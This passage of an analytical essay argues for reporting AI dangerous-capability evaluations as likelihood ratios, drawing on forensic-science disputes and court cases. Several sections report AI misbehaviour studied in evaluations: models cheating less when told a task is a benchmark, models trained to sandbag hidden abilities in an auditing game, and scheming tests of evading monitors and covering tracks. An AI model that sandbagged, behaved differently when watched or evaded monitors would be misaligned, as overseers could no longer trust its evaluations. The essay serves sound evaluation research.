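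Evaluators should also fit their ratios on older models and test them on newer ones, because they face the same task with every release. A much higher Cllr on the newer models would show that the ratios were out of date. In a quick experiment, the blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%, but it reduced Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. Someone with data only on Fable 5.1 would have concluded that the line hardly mattered. The result is tentative and concerns cheating, not capability, but splitting the data by date is meant to reveal this kind of change.

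Neither design helps if the newer models' labels come from tests that those models also recognise. In that case, evaluators need blind tests with models whose ability only the organisers know. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, run by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two could do certain tasks much better than they normally showed, which the organisers could verify with a password that released their full performance. The other three were honest. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which were which.

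It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. With the small-sample correction used earlier, an accusation in the first round had a likelihood ratio of about 0.6, meaning that honest models were slightly more likely to be accused than sandbagging ones. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models are too few to establish a rate. The people who made these models were also deliberately trying to fool the investigators, so sandbagging that arose by accident might be easier to find.

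The exercise had more encouraging results for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored both models' full performance. It also improved some honest models, so it could not reliably detect sandbagging. That is not a problem for evaluators of dangerous capabilities, who want to find out what the model can do, whatever the reason for its low score. The reference models would need the same training for a fair comparison.

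Success with two models from a single base model is weak evidence. Even if the two models were independent, the training could still fail on as many as 78% of sandbagging models, in which case it would reduce s only from 0.2 to about 0.16. Taylor and colleagues add that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform for reasons of their own. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can supply a correct example of an attack that no human has discovered.

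A similar exercise could test likelihood ratios directly. The organisers would choose a harmless skill, prepare models with and without it, and have some of the capable ones hide it. Evaluators would report a ratio for each model, and the organisers would score the ratios with Cllr. This would show how well evaluators cope when models hide a skill, but not how often real models hide one.

### Do threshold verdicts avoid these problems?

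A verdict of "not crossed" depends on the same assumptions. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 largely because of its weaknesses, and the verdict on Opus 5.5 relied on its similarity to that model. A model hiding its ability would also show weaknesses. There is no sign that either model did this, but the verdicts are only as reliable as the case that neither did.

Developers sometimes state this. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that abilities may change suddenly with scale, and that test awareness may be more common than it thinks. Readers still cannot tell from such a list how much each possibility weakens the conclusion. An evaluator can show them by reporting a ratio for several values of s, and they can then use whichever value they find plausible.

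Threshold frameworks offer some protection, because a developer can set the threshold well below the capability level it fears. That margin covers modest under-elicitation, but not a jump from 5% to 71% or a model that hides an ability completely. These problems pose much less risk to "crossed" verdicts based on a demonstrated success and to the corresponding ratios.

Sometimes the best report is that the test showed very little. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given how often the model mentioned being tested and how little time Apollo had. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. A threshold framework can naturally record such a result only as "not crossed", whereas a likelihood ratio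 close to 1 expresses it exactly.

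## Can expert judgement supply a ratio where data are missing?

An expert can produce a likelihood ratio without reference data by estimating, from experience, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. But other people cannot tell how much to trust the ratio unless they know how well the expert has judged similar cases with known answers. Forensic scientists have argued for years about whether such ratios belong in court. Evaluators of AI models face the same problem, since they have few reference models for the most dangerous capabilities.

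ENFSI's guideline lets experts base the probabilities on documented experience, while Morrison wants scientists to calculate them from relevant data. Sometimes experts have only experience to rely on. For example, a pathologist might have to say whether a light or a heavy blow caused an injury, but researchers can't hit people to collect reference data. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the "Degree of Force"* argues that the pathologist should still compare the two probabilities, because the same logic applies with or without numerical data.

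### Whose ratio is it?

Lund and Iyer (2017), statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, raise a more basic objection in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. They point out that Bayes' theorem describes how one person's beliefs should change, so a juror should multiply her prior odds by her own likelihood ratio. If she uses the expert's ratio instead, she mixes two people's beliefs, and Bayesian theory does not justify the result.

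The two ratios can differ even if the juror and the expert agree on all the data, because a rival proposition usually covers several possibilities. In an earlier example, a test was positive for 90% of capable models, 50% of near misses (recent models that just fell short) and 2% of weak older models. Someone who thinks a new model, if it lacks the capability, is 90% likely to be a near miss should give a positive result a ratio of 2. Someone who thinks a near miss is 10% likely should give it a ratio of 13. The ratio therefore depends partly on prior beliefs, which experts are supposed to leave to others.

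Lund and Iyer accept that a ratio can be a useful way to communicate, but only with an extensive uncertainty analysis. The expert lists several sets of assumptions, from strict to loose (an "assumptions lattice"), and works out the range of ratios that reasonable models could give under each set. Looser assumptions allow more models and so produce wider ranges, and together the ranges form an "uncertainty pyramid".

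In the earlier example, the model that scored 80 points had a ratio of 400, 42 or 7.1, depending on whether the scores of models without the capability had a standard deviation of 10, 12 or 15. An evaluator who is sure the standard deviation lies between 10 and 12 would report a range of 42 to 400, while one who thinks it could be as high as 15 would report 7.1 to 400. The range would be wider still if the scores might not follow a bell curve.

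### Did Lund and Iyer attack a straw man?

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, reply that nobody advocates the practice Lund and Iyer criticise. In court, the expert explains the ratio, lawyers challenge it, and the jury accepts, rejects or adjusts it. They add that experts already examine how much their assumptions affect the ratio, and that a ratio has no "true value", because a probability describes what someone knows.

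Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, answered the straw-man charge with quotations. In 1992, for example, Robertson and Vignaux recommended that an expert in a paternity case tell the court that "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Robertson also co-wrote the 2018 reply. Jurors can still disbelieve an expert who testifies this way, but the charge goes too far.

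Morrison (2017) makes the same charge for a different reason in *A response to "NIST experts urge caution in use of courtroom evidence presentation method"*, arguing that a ratio need not rest on an expert's untested judgement. If the expert has tested the system under conditions like those of the case, the system's performance in those tests justifies the jury in using its output. Jurors who find the performance only fair can use a more cautious value. Morrison thinks researchers, not the court, should consider whether another model would have given a different number.

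This is a good answer for voice comparison, where scientists can run such tests, but it does not help an expert who has no test data. Gittelson and colleagues still want that expert to use likelihood ratios. They say that even a purely qualitative opinion should rest on the two probabilities in the ratio, and they worry that experts without data will otherwise feel free to abandon logic. Lund and Iyer's critics thus disagree about cases where data are missing.

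Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018), in a commentary on the 2017 article, defend the ratio with a proof by the statistician I. J. Good. The proof assumes that the value of a piece of evidence depends only on x and y, its probabilities under the two propositions. Adding the irrelevant fact that a coin landed heads halves both probabilities but should not change the value of the evidence. The same holds for an irrelevant fact of any probability, so the value can depend only on x divided by y.

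The proof is a strong reason to think in ratios. But it takes x and y as given, so it does not show where an expert without data should get them, or why anyone else should adopt the expert's numbers.

### Treating an opinion as a test result

Lund and Iyer instead propose treating the expert's opinion as one more piece of evidence. A juror who hears "identified" should ask how likely this expert would be to say so if the proposition were true, and how likely if it were false.

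Suppose someone weighing an expert's opinion knows nothing about his record, and assumes only that he says "identified" more often when the identification is correct than when it is wrong. If she considers every pair of rates for these two cases that fits the assumption equally plausible, the average rates are 2/3 and 1/3, so his opinion has a likelihood ratio of only 2, however confident he sounds. If he then shows her tests in which he said "identified" in 95% of true cases and 5% of false ones, her ratio rises towards 19 as the number of tests grows.

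Lund and Iyer (2024) repeat the exercise in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, using results from the study of 169 fingerprint examiners. This time the expert can also answer "inconclusive" or "exclusion". The juror starts with a ratio of 4 for an identification, and the study's results raise it to 358. Dividing the observed rates would give about 418, but the juror's ratio is lower because the study, though large, leaves some uncertainty about the true rates.

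A record can also show that "inconclusive" is not a neutral answer, as in the cartridge-case study described earlier. In another such study, examiners answered "inconclusive" in about 1% of same-gun comparisons and 34% of different-gun comparisons, so the answer had a likelihood ratio of about 1/33 for the same gun.

On this approach, it hardly matters whether the expert gives a number, a word or a score in arbitrary units, because the recipient interprets it from the record. A method also never becomes "validated", since each further test adds a little more information. Lund and Iyer concede that few recipients would do the calculation formally.

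The approach is a useful check on expert judgement about AI. A panel of biologists might report a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of the claim that a model can help make a weapon. If, in earlier trials, they reported ratios of about 100 for 9 of 10 models that had the capability and 1 of 10 that lacked it, the small-sample correction used earlier changes those rates to 10 in 12 and 2 in 12. A reader should therefore treat the panel's "100" as a ratio of about 5.

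No expert panel has a comparable track record for biological weapons, because scoring the experts would require the same reference models that evaluators lack. The blind tests with harmless skills suggested earlier could substitute for that record, but someone would still have to judge whether experts who do well on those tests would also do well at assessing weapons capabilities.

### A court rejects a formula

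In 2010, the English Court of Appeal considered a likelihood ratio based on weak data. A man known as T had been convicted of murder partly because of footwear marks. An expert from the Forensic Science Service had compared the marks with Nike trainers from T's house and told the jury there was "moderate" scientific support for the claim that T's shoes had made the marks.

Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011) explain in *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* that the expert had reached this phrase by multiplying four ratios, which he did not mention in his report or testimony.

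| Feature | Basis | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sole pattern | 20% of shoes examined in the service's laboratories had it | 5 |
| Size | 3% of shoes sold with that pattern were size 11, but the size that left the marks was uncertain | About 10 |
| Wear | About half of the relevant trainers would show similar wear | 2 |
| Damage | Treated as neutral | 1 |
| All four | | About 100 |

Under cross-examination, the expert gave different figures. Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with this sole in roughly ten years, and British shops had sold about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. Those figures suggest a ratio of about 380 for the pattern alone, not 5. The laboratory figure was probably more relevant, because it came from shoes that had turned up in investigations, but neither dataset was designed for estimating such a ratio. The court worried that the sales figures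 had made the evidence look stronger than it was.

The court allowed T's appeal. It criticised the expert's report for leaving out his reasoning and decided that footwear data were too unreliable to use in a formula. Fashion, counterfeiting and local availability affect how common a shoe is, and nobody had measured their effects. Examiners could still give an opinion based on experience, but should not call it "scientific".

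Oddly, this remedy could let an expert say more by ignoring imperfect data than by using them. According to *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012), a later appeal judgment indicated that an expert may even state how probable it is that a shoe made a mark, provided the opinion comes solely from experience and not from systematically collected data.

Redmayne and colleagues welcome the demand for openness but defend the arithmetic, because it lets a second expert check each step. For example, according to teaching material from the Open University, the marks showed damage that did not match T's trainers, so the ratio for damage should have been below 1. Nobody could make that objection at the trial, because the numbers were only in the expert's working papers.

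The Forensic Institute, which found those papers while reviewing the evidence for the defence, interprets the judgment in its *Commentary on the case of R v T on footwear mark evidence* (2011) as an objection to hidden reasoning and poor data, not as a ban on likelihood ratios. That seems right, since the court left room for ratios where reliable statistics exist. An AI developer that calculated a ratio privately and published only "moderate evidence" would repeat the expert's mistake.

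### Six reviewers who chose words

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the reviewers considered giving ratios but decided against it. They were examining Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that such harm would require both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. It used tests to argue that Gemini lacked these capabilities.

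Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or four person-months. For each claim, they asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. This is the comparison a likelihood ratio makes, but they published no point estimates. They considered the probabilities highly subjective. The pieces of evidence also overlapped, and the main disputes were about what the tests measured and whether the results would carry over to real use.

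They chose from five categories instead: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| Gemini did poorly on the tests | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| Gemini lacks the ability | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

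The bottom row matters most for safety. We would expect Gemini's failures if it lacked these abilities, but also if the tests were too narrow, or if tools and long-term memory would make the model more capable in real use. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other required it to get past an active monitor. Failure on a third, about strategic rule-breaking, could reflect poor planning.

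The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers with no stealth involved. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or ruled out sandbagging, and the reviewers could not tell whether it had used the argument in deciding to release the model. A likelihood ratio for the test results could not have resolved these problems.

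The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the tests from several angles, but they said the outputs "were not directly useful". Their experience suggests that a number may not settle such a dispute.

An estimated ratio could still have shown what the dispute was about. Suppose a model without real stealth would fail the tests 95% of the time. If a model with real stealth would fail only 20% of the time, then failing the tests has a likelihood ratio of 0.21 and lowers a 10% probability of real stealth to 2.3%. If the tests are so narrow that the stealthy model would fail 70% of the time, the ratio is 0.74 and the probability falls only to 7.6%. People who disagree about what the tests measure are disagreeing about how often a stealthy model would fail them, and they could look for evidence on that.

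### When may ratios be multiplied?

Two results can always be combined by this rule:

combined ratio = ratio for the first result × ratio for the second result, given the first

The second ratio must compare how probable the second result is among models that have already produced the first. If the results are independent in the sense explained earlier, an evaluator can multiply the separate ratios. If similar tests tend to give the same result, this multiplication counts some of the evidence twice. The footwear expert followed the rule by basing his ratio for size only on shoes with the matching pattern.

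DeepMind ran 11 tests of situational awareness, and nine of them required the model to notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. The other two each tested something different, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests.

Suppose a model with the capability would fail each test half the time, and a model without it would always fail. A single failure then has a likelihood ratio of one half. The table shows the effect of failing all 11 tests, starting from a 10% probability that the model has the capability.

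| Relationship among the nine similar tests | Reduction in the odds | Probability after 11 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2,048-fold | 0.005% |
| After one failure, a capable model fails each of the others 90% of the time | About 19-fold | 0.6% |
| Always the same result | 8-fold | 1.4% |

With the earlier 1% cut-off for adding safeguards, a developer would drop the safeguards in the first two cases and keep them in the third. The middle row also shows that counting the tests as exactly three may be too cautious, because similar tests can still add some information. But three may also be too many. The reviewers note that a model might fail because it lacks persistence or skill with tools, and either weakness could affect all 11 tests.

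An evaluator who has to judge how much the tests overlap without data should report the result for more than one degree of overlap. Multiplying 11 ratios as if the tests were independent also relies on a judgement about overlap, which is a poor one in this case.

### Verbal scales and ranges

When an expert has only a rough idea of how strong the evidence is, describing it in words avoids false precision and discourages readers from multiplying unreliable numbers, but it can hide large differences. On the Forensic Science Service's scale, "moderate support" meant a ratio between 10 and 100. A ratio of 10 would raise a probability of 1% to 9%, while a ratio of 100 would raise it to 50%. The footwear expert's ratio was at the top of this band, and a slightly higher one would have been called "moderately strong".

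Verbal ratings are also hard to combine. Two independent findings of "moderate support" have a combined ratio between 100 and 10,000. Lund and Iyer point out that nobody can multiply prior odds by a phrase. Redmayne and colleagues warn that, without numbers behind the words, a cautious expert's "moderate support" may mean the same as a less careful expert's "very strong support".

The DeepMind reviewers' categories have this weakness because the reviewers attached no numbers to them. The scale is also lopsided, with three grades of evidence for a claim and only one against. If a test had strongly suggested that Gemini could scheme, the reviewers would have had to put that result in the same category as one that only weakly suggested it.

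A range of ratios is usually the better compromise. Lund and Iyer (2022) argue that when several models fit the data, choosing one is a matter of preference, not expertise, so the expert should report results from as many plausible models as possible. Even then, the range is incomplete, because nobody can try every model. Gittelson and colleagues add that the choice of model often accounts for only a small part of the variation, since experts make many other judgements before they calculate anything. An evaluator should therefore state which assumptions produce each end of the range.

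Suppose a panel judges that a clean set of tests has a likelihood ratio between 1/20 and 1/3. A 10% probability of danger would then fall to between 0.6% and 3.6%. If the developer would add safeguards at any probability above 33%, the panel doesn't need to agree on an exact ratio, because the whole range leads to the same decision. If the cut-off is 1%, the panel has to narrow the range. If the lower end depends on treating similar tests as independent, another similar test would help little, and the panel should ask for a different kind.

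## Would ratios lead to better decisions than thresholds?

A likelihood ratio carries more information than a threshold verdict, and people who disagree about the risks can all use it. But a threshold can commit a developer, before it knows the result, to act if the threshold is crossed, which a ratio alone cannot do. The most promising arrangement is for evaluators to report the ratio and for a separate body to compare it with a cut-off that body chose beforehand. Readers might still misunderstand the ratio, as jurors, judges and lawyers often do in experiments.

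### When does a result justify release?

Suppose a developer must either release a model or delay it, and releasing a dangerous model costs L times as much as needlessly delaying a safe one. It should release the model if the expected cost of doing so is no higher than the expected cost of delay:

P(dangerous, given the result) × L ≤ P(safe, given the result) × 1

Rearranging gives posterior odds of at most 1/L, and dividing both sides by the prior odds gives the rule in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*:

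release if likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ (L × prior odds)

Suppose clean results on a set of tests have a likelihood ratio of 0.05, and two companies are deciding what to do with the same model. One would run it on its own servers, where it could withdraw the model if something went wrong, while the other would publish it for anyone to download and could not recall it.

| | Own servers | Free download |
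|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of danger | 10% | 10% |
| L | 100 | 1,000 |
| Highest ratio that justifies release | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Decision after a ratio of 0.05 | Release | Delay |

Both companies are right. An official who agreed with the first company about costs but put the prior probability at 25% would need a ratio of 0.03 or lower to accept the release, and so should object to it. All three can use the same report, but if it said only "threshold not crossed", none of them could tell whether the evidence was strong enough for their purposes.

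The rule also shows how much testing a decision requires. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts at even odds and sets L at 100, and so needs a ratio of 0.01. If the test is a list of independent prompts and the safer harm rate is half the riskier one, a clean run must contain 915 prompts when the riskier rate is 1 in 100, but 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000. The earlier clean run of 520 prompts gave a ratio of 0.77, far above the 0.01 this regulator needs.

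This picture is simplified, since real developers can also restrict access or add safeguards, and nobody knows L precisely. If two people's estimates of L differ by a factor of ten, their cut-offs will too. The rule doesn't settle that disagreement, but it separates it from disagreement about the test.

### What a pass mark discards

A threshold can give opposite verdicts on nearly identical scores, a weakness forensic statisticians call the "cliff-edge effect". In the earlier test, where capable models averaged 60 points and the others 40, a pass mark of 50 falls between scores of 51 and 49, which are almost equally weak evidence, with likelihood ratios of 1.2 and 0.8.

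A badly placed pass mark can be worse than no test. The table compares three policies applied to 1,000 models, of which 100 have the capability, with L set to 100. Losses are measured in units of one needless delay.

| Policy | Dangerous models released | Safe models delayed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release every model scoring below 50 | 15.9 | 143 | About 1,730 |
| Delay every model | 0 | 900 | 900 |
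| Release every model scoring below 38 | 1.4 | 521 | About 660 |

A mark of 50 is far too lenient when a dangerous release is 100 times as bad as a delay, though it looks natural because it lies halfway between the two averages. The decision rule sets the mark at 38, because a score of 38 has a ratio of 0.09.

However, the best policy in the table is itself a threshold. For one decision-maker who has settled on priors and on how bad each kind of error would be, a well-chosen pass mark leads to exactly the same decisions as the ratio. The ratio is more useful when several people must rely on the same test, because they may need different pass marks. The company offering free downloads, for example, would need one of about 26.

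### The case for thresholds

A company about to release a model has strong reasons to interpret the evidence favourably, and under the decision rule it can adjust two numbers, the prior probability and L. Suppose a test comes back positive, with a likelihood ratio of 8. If the prior is 10% and L is 100, the company should clearly delay. But a manager who wanted to release could argue that the prior was really 1% and L only 10. The cut-off would then be 9.9, which is above 8, so the rule would justify release. Neither of the manager's numbers is absurd, and nobody could prove them wrong before the release date.

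A threshold agreed in advance prevents that argument. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) draw on their experience of designing cybersecurity tests. They want evaluators to start from the decision the test will inform, work out who might cause harm and how, identify the abilities those people lack, and only then set a threshold. Experts should be able to agree on whether a result exceeds it. They argue that disagreements are acceptable during test design but do much more damage during the final assessment.

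Their main example concerns software developers who work inside critical infrastructure and might attack it. Such people already have ordinary programming skills and can easily learn about the target, so one possible threshold is that the model can write malicious code and spread it through the network with a high probability of escaping standard security tools. This is much easier to check than whether the model poses an "unacceptable risk", which is partly why Gekker and colleagues prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds.

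Many current thresholds are less clear. Observers could not tell what result would have put Claude Mythos 5.2 over Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, so that threshold did not settle the argument in advance. A vague threshold conveys less information than a ratio and does little to commit the developer to a decision.

Thresholds are also easier to enforce. An auditor can check whether a score exceeded a published threshold and whether the promised safeguards followed, but would struggle to show that a company's prior was insincere. Enforcement still needs someone with the power to impose a penalty. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, noted that developers' voluntary commitments stated no consequences for breaking them.

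Bova and colleagues also show how a threshold can trigger too late. In their mathematical model, tests form a scale of increasing danger, and an AI system fails every test above its true level but may also fail some below it. If the tests are equally sensitive along the scale, then

P(detecting that the system has crossed the threshold) = 1 − e^(−r × d)

where d is how far the system has passed the threshold and r is the sensitivity of the tests. With r equal to 1, the tests detect a system half a unit past the threshold 39% of the time, one unit past it 63% of the time, and two units past it 86% of the time. A system that has only just crossed will almost certainly escape detection, which is another reason for the safety margin described earlier.

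In the same model, a system one unit past the threshold receives the verdict "not crossed" 37% of the time, and a system below the threshold always receives it. The likelihood ratio for that verdict is therefore 0.37, which would lower a 10% probability of danger only to about 4%.

### How a developer could bias a ratio

A developer can change the ratio a lot through its choice of reference models. The earlier test flagged 90% of capable models, 2% of weak older ones and 50% of recent near misses, so the likelihood ratio for a flagged model is 45 if the weak older models are the reference group and 1.8 if the near misses are.

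| Models standing for "lacks the capability" | Ratio for a positive result | Ratio for a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak older models | 45 | 0.10 |
| Recent near misses | 1.8 | 0.20 |

A developer that saw the result before choosing which models to use could pick the recent ones after a positive and the older ones after a negative. Starting from a 10% probability of danger, it would report 17% after a positive, when the older models would have given 83%, and 1.1% after a negative, when the recent models would have given 2.2%. Each calculation would be correct, and a reader who saw only one of them would have no reason to suspect that the developer had picked the lower figure.

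The choice of capable models can change the ratio even more. If they are all far above the threshold, the test might catch 99% of them, and a negative result would have a ratio of about 0.01 when the older models are the comparison group. If they are barely above it, the test might catch only 60%, and a negative result would have a ratio of 0.8 when the recent near misses are the comparison group, which makes it almost useless.

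A developer could also choose convenient claims to report ratios for. Failing a hard test may be strong evidence that a model cannot replace a team of weapons experts, but weak evidence that it cannot help such a team. The developer could report only the ratio for the first claim and let readers apply it to the second.

Forensic scientists know this problem. Sallavaci, in *Algorithms on Trial*, warns that courts may take a huge likelihood ratio about whose DNA is in a sample as equally strong evidence of what that person did, which could cause miscarriages of justice. Critics also object that the laboratory chooses the defence's hypothesis on its behalf. Sallavaci defends likelihood ratios and thinks much of this criticism confuses evaluating evidence with deciding guilt, but wants examiners to state which questions their findings do not address.

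Advance registration would prevent the after-the-fact choices. Before testing, the developer would deposit a dated plan with an outside body. The plan would cover the propositions, the reference models, the scoring rule, the number of trials and the elicitation effort. Kaur also wants developers to register their decision criteria. Critics could then object to a biased comparison before anyone knew which side it would favour.

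Registration would not stop a developer from testing the model privately and then registering whichever design suited it. Independent bodies could make this harder by keeping some test questions secret, as Kaur proposes, and by choosing the reference models themselves. Threshold verdicts need the same protection, because a developer can keep a score below a fixed mark by putting little effort into elicitation.

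### How well do people understand the numbers?

Forensic researchers have run many experiments on this. They usually ask people for their odds that a suspect left a trace, show them an expert's report, and ask again. Dividing the second odds by the first gives the "effective" likelihood ratio, which is the weight the person actually gave the evidence.

Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 papers in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* and found that people gave the evidence far too little weight in almost every experiment. When participants were given a ratio of one million, the median change in their odds was often less than tenfold. This happened whether the evidence was presented as numbers, words or match probabilities, and no format was consistently better.

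Some of this caution may be sensible. In one experiment, people gave the same ratio less weight for footwear than for DNA, perhaps because they doubted that shoe prints could be such strong evidence. Jurors should also allow for laboratory mistakes. But to cut a ratio from one million to ten for that reason alone, they would have to believe that laboratories wrongly report such a match for about one innocent person in ten. The experiments may also exaggerate the caution, since seven of the papers asked about guilt, while the expert's ratio concerned only the source of the trace.

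People distinguished strong evidence from weak, but perhaps only crudely. In one experiment, ratios of 5 and 55 had about the same effect, and ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000 had about the same effect as one another. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may respond to a single boundary between 100 and 450. If so, people turn a ratio back into something like a threshold verdict, and most ratios that an AI evaluator could defend would fall below that boundary.

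Verbal scales led to a more serious mistake. Some readers treated "weak or limited support" for the prosecution as evidence for the defence:

| How the expert expressed weak evidence against the defendant | People who became less suspicious |
|---|---|
| Words alone | 64% |
| A mark on a line | 38% |
| Words plus the complete verbal scale | 32% |
| A numerical likelihood ratio | 13% |

They may have assumed that a prosecution expert with stronger evidence would have mentioned it. The same misreading would be dangerous in an AI report. A board told there was "weak evidence" that a model can help build a weapon might feel reassured, when it should have become slightly more worried.

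The scales also differ. One based on ENFSI's guideline defines "very strong support" as a ratio between 10,000 and one million. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* cites a statistical scale on which "very strong evidence" begins at 30. The paper found that examiners' verbal conclusions overstated fairly modest ratios.

Explaining likelihood ratios to lay people seems to help very little. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed people videos of expert testimony with or without an explanation of the ratios. Of those who heard the explanation, 3% updated by the right amount, compared with 0.7% of those who did not. These figures exclude people who started at even odds, because their answers are ambiguous. The prosecutor's fallacy was about as common with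 the explanation (13%) as without it (17%).

### Are error rates easier to understand?

An alternative is to report how often the examiner or test is right. Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2022), in *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence*, gave 738 people a murder case with a fingerprint. Some read a likelihood ratio, and others read how many of 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs examiners had judged correctly. Stronger evidence raised people's judgements about who left the print much more when they read the accuracy figures than when they read a likelihood ratio.

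Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. In the weakest error-rate report, examiners were right half the time, which makes their evidence worthless, with a likelihood ratio of 1. The weakest likelihood ratio presented was 5. People therefore had good reason to respond more to the range of error rates than to the range of likelihood ratios.

In their second experiment, with 499 people, some participants received a likelihood ratio of 5.5 million together with the examiners' accuracy. When the accuracy was 99%, they put the chance that the print was the defendant's at 90% on average. When the accuracy was 63%, their average was 66%, close to the 63% given by people who never saw the ratio. Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the ratio to have more influence, but ignoring it was reasonable, because if examiners are right only 63% of the time, their report of a match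 has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, whatever number they attach to it.

In a trial with 329 medical and psychology students, 36% of answers about a single medical test were correct when the students had counts, compared with 22% when they had odds and likelihood ratios. When the students had to combine two tests, only 5% of answers were correct with counts and 11% with likelihood ratios. Someone evaluating AI models could therefore report both counts and the ratio, and leave combining several tests to an analyst. For example, the report could state that a test flagged 80 of 100 capable models and 10 of 100 others, for a ratio of 8.

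### R v Adams

An English court once asked jurors to do the whole calculation. Denis Adams stood trial for rape, and the only evidence against him was a DNA match. The victim had described a man in his twenties, but Adams was 37. She did not pick him out of an identity parade and said he didn't fit her description. His girlfriend testified that he had spent the night with her. The prosecution put the probability of a chance match at 1 in 200 million. The defence thought 1 in 20 million, or even 1 in 2 million, was more appropriate.

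The defence called a statistician, Peter Donnelly, to teach the jury Bayes' theorem so that they could weigh the DNA against the other evidence. The jury convicted, but in 1996 the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge had not told jurors what to do if they preferred not to use the theorem. For the retrial, experts from both sides wrote a questionnaire with boxes for the jurors' probabilities and a formula for combining them. Two of the questions were about how likely the victim would be to say that Adams looked nothing like her attacker, first if he were the attacker and then if he were not. The second jury also convicted. The Court of Appeal upheld the verdict but strongly criticised the use of Bayes' theorem in the courtroom.

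The method could have shown jurors how much the dispute over the DNA mattered. Suppose a juror started with odds of 1 to 500,000 that Adams was the attacker, then gave the victim's evidence a ratio of 1/16 and the alibi a ratio of 1/2. The probability that Adams was the attacker would be 93% with a match probability of 1 in 200 million, 56% with 1 in 20 million, and 11% with 1 in 2 million.

But few jurors could produce such numbers with confidence, and the court recommended a simpler explanation. If the match probability is 1 in 20 million, judges should tell jurors that two or three other people in Britain would probably match, and ask them whether the remaining evidence shows that the defendant is the guilty one.

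### Would regulators and company boards do better?

Experience with forensic reports doesn't seem to be enough to interpret them correctly. In *The interpretation of forensic conclusions by criminal justice professionals* (2020), 269 detectives, prosecutors, judges and other professionals assessed 768 fingerprint reports in a questionnaire. They got about a quarter of the questions wrong and generally overestimated their own understanding. They rated strong evidence similarly whether the conclusion was categorical, verbal or numerical. Most underestimated the strength of weak categorical conclusions, although in other respects they understood these better than weak likelihood ratios. *The Interpretation of Forensic Conclusions by Professionals and Students* (2023) compared the same professionals with 96 students and found no significant difference.

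An institution's reputation may add to the problem. De Roo, Stevens and de Poot (2025), in *The impact of institutional authority on forensic evidence evaluation*, gave 133 Dutch judges, lawyers and prosecutors one sound report and one with three unsupported claims and two examples of the prosecutor's fallacy. On average, the participants could not tell them apart. When they missed the flaws, they examined reports from well-known institutions less critically. Officials might likewise be less critical of a report from a leading AI company.

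Regulators and boards have advantages over a jury. They can employ statisticians, question the evaluators, take weeks over a report, and learn from one model to the next. They also don't have to do the arithmetic in their heads, because an analyst can show them the posterior probability for several priors. The experiments are therefore a good argument against sending a board a ratio on its own, but a weaker one against calculating the ratio at all.

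A number's precision also needs empirical support. *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* reports interviews with people in the American justice system. All three defence lawyers rejected categorical identifications. But participants did not necessarily think probabilities were better, and all opposed numbers with no empirical basis.

### Evaluators report, and someone else decides

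In the combined form, a regulator, or a board committee with no stake in the release date, would set the prior odds and L for each kind of release and publish the resulting cut-offs before testing. Evaluators would then report a likelihood ratio, its error rates and a plausible range. A separate body would decide on the release by applying the cut-off, without reopening the argument about priors.

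With a prior probability of 10%, the schedule might be:

| Kind of release | L | Highest acceptable ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A few vetted customers | 10 | 0.9 |
| General access on the developer's servers | 100 | 0.09 |
| Free download | 1,000 | 0.009 |

A ratio of 0.05 would allow the first two. If the evaluators gave a range of 0.02 to 0.15, general access would depend on which end the body used, so the body should also decide that beforehand. The upper end would be the cautious choice. The developer could then start with vetted customers while the evaluators ran a different kind of test.

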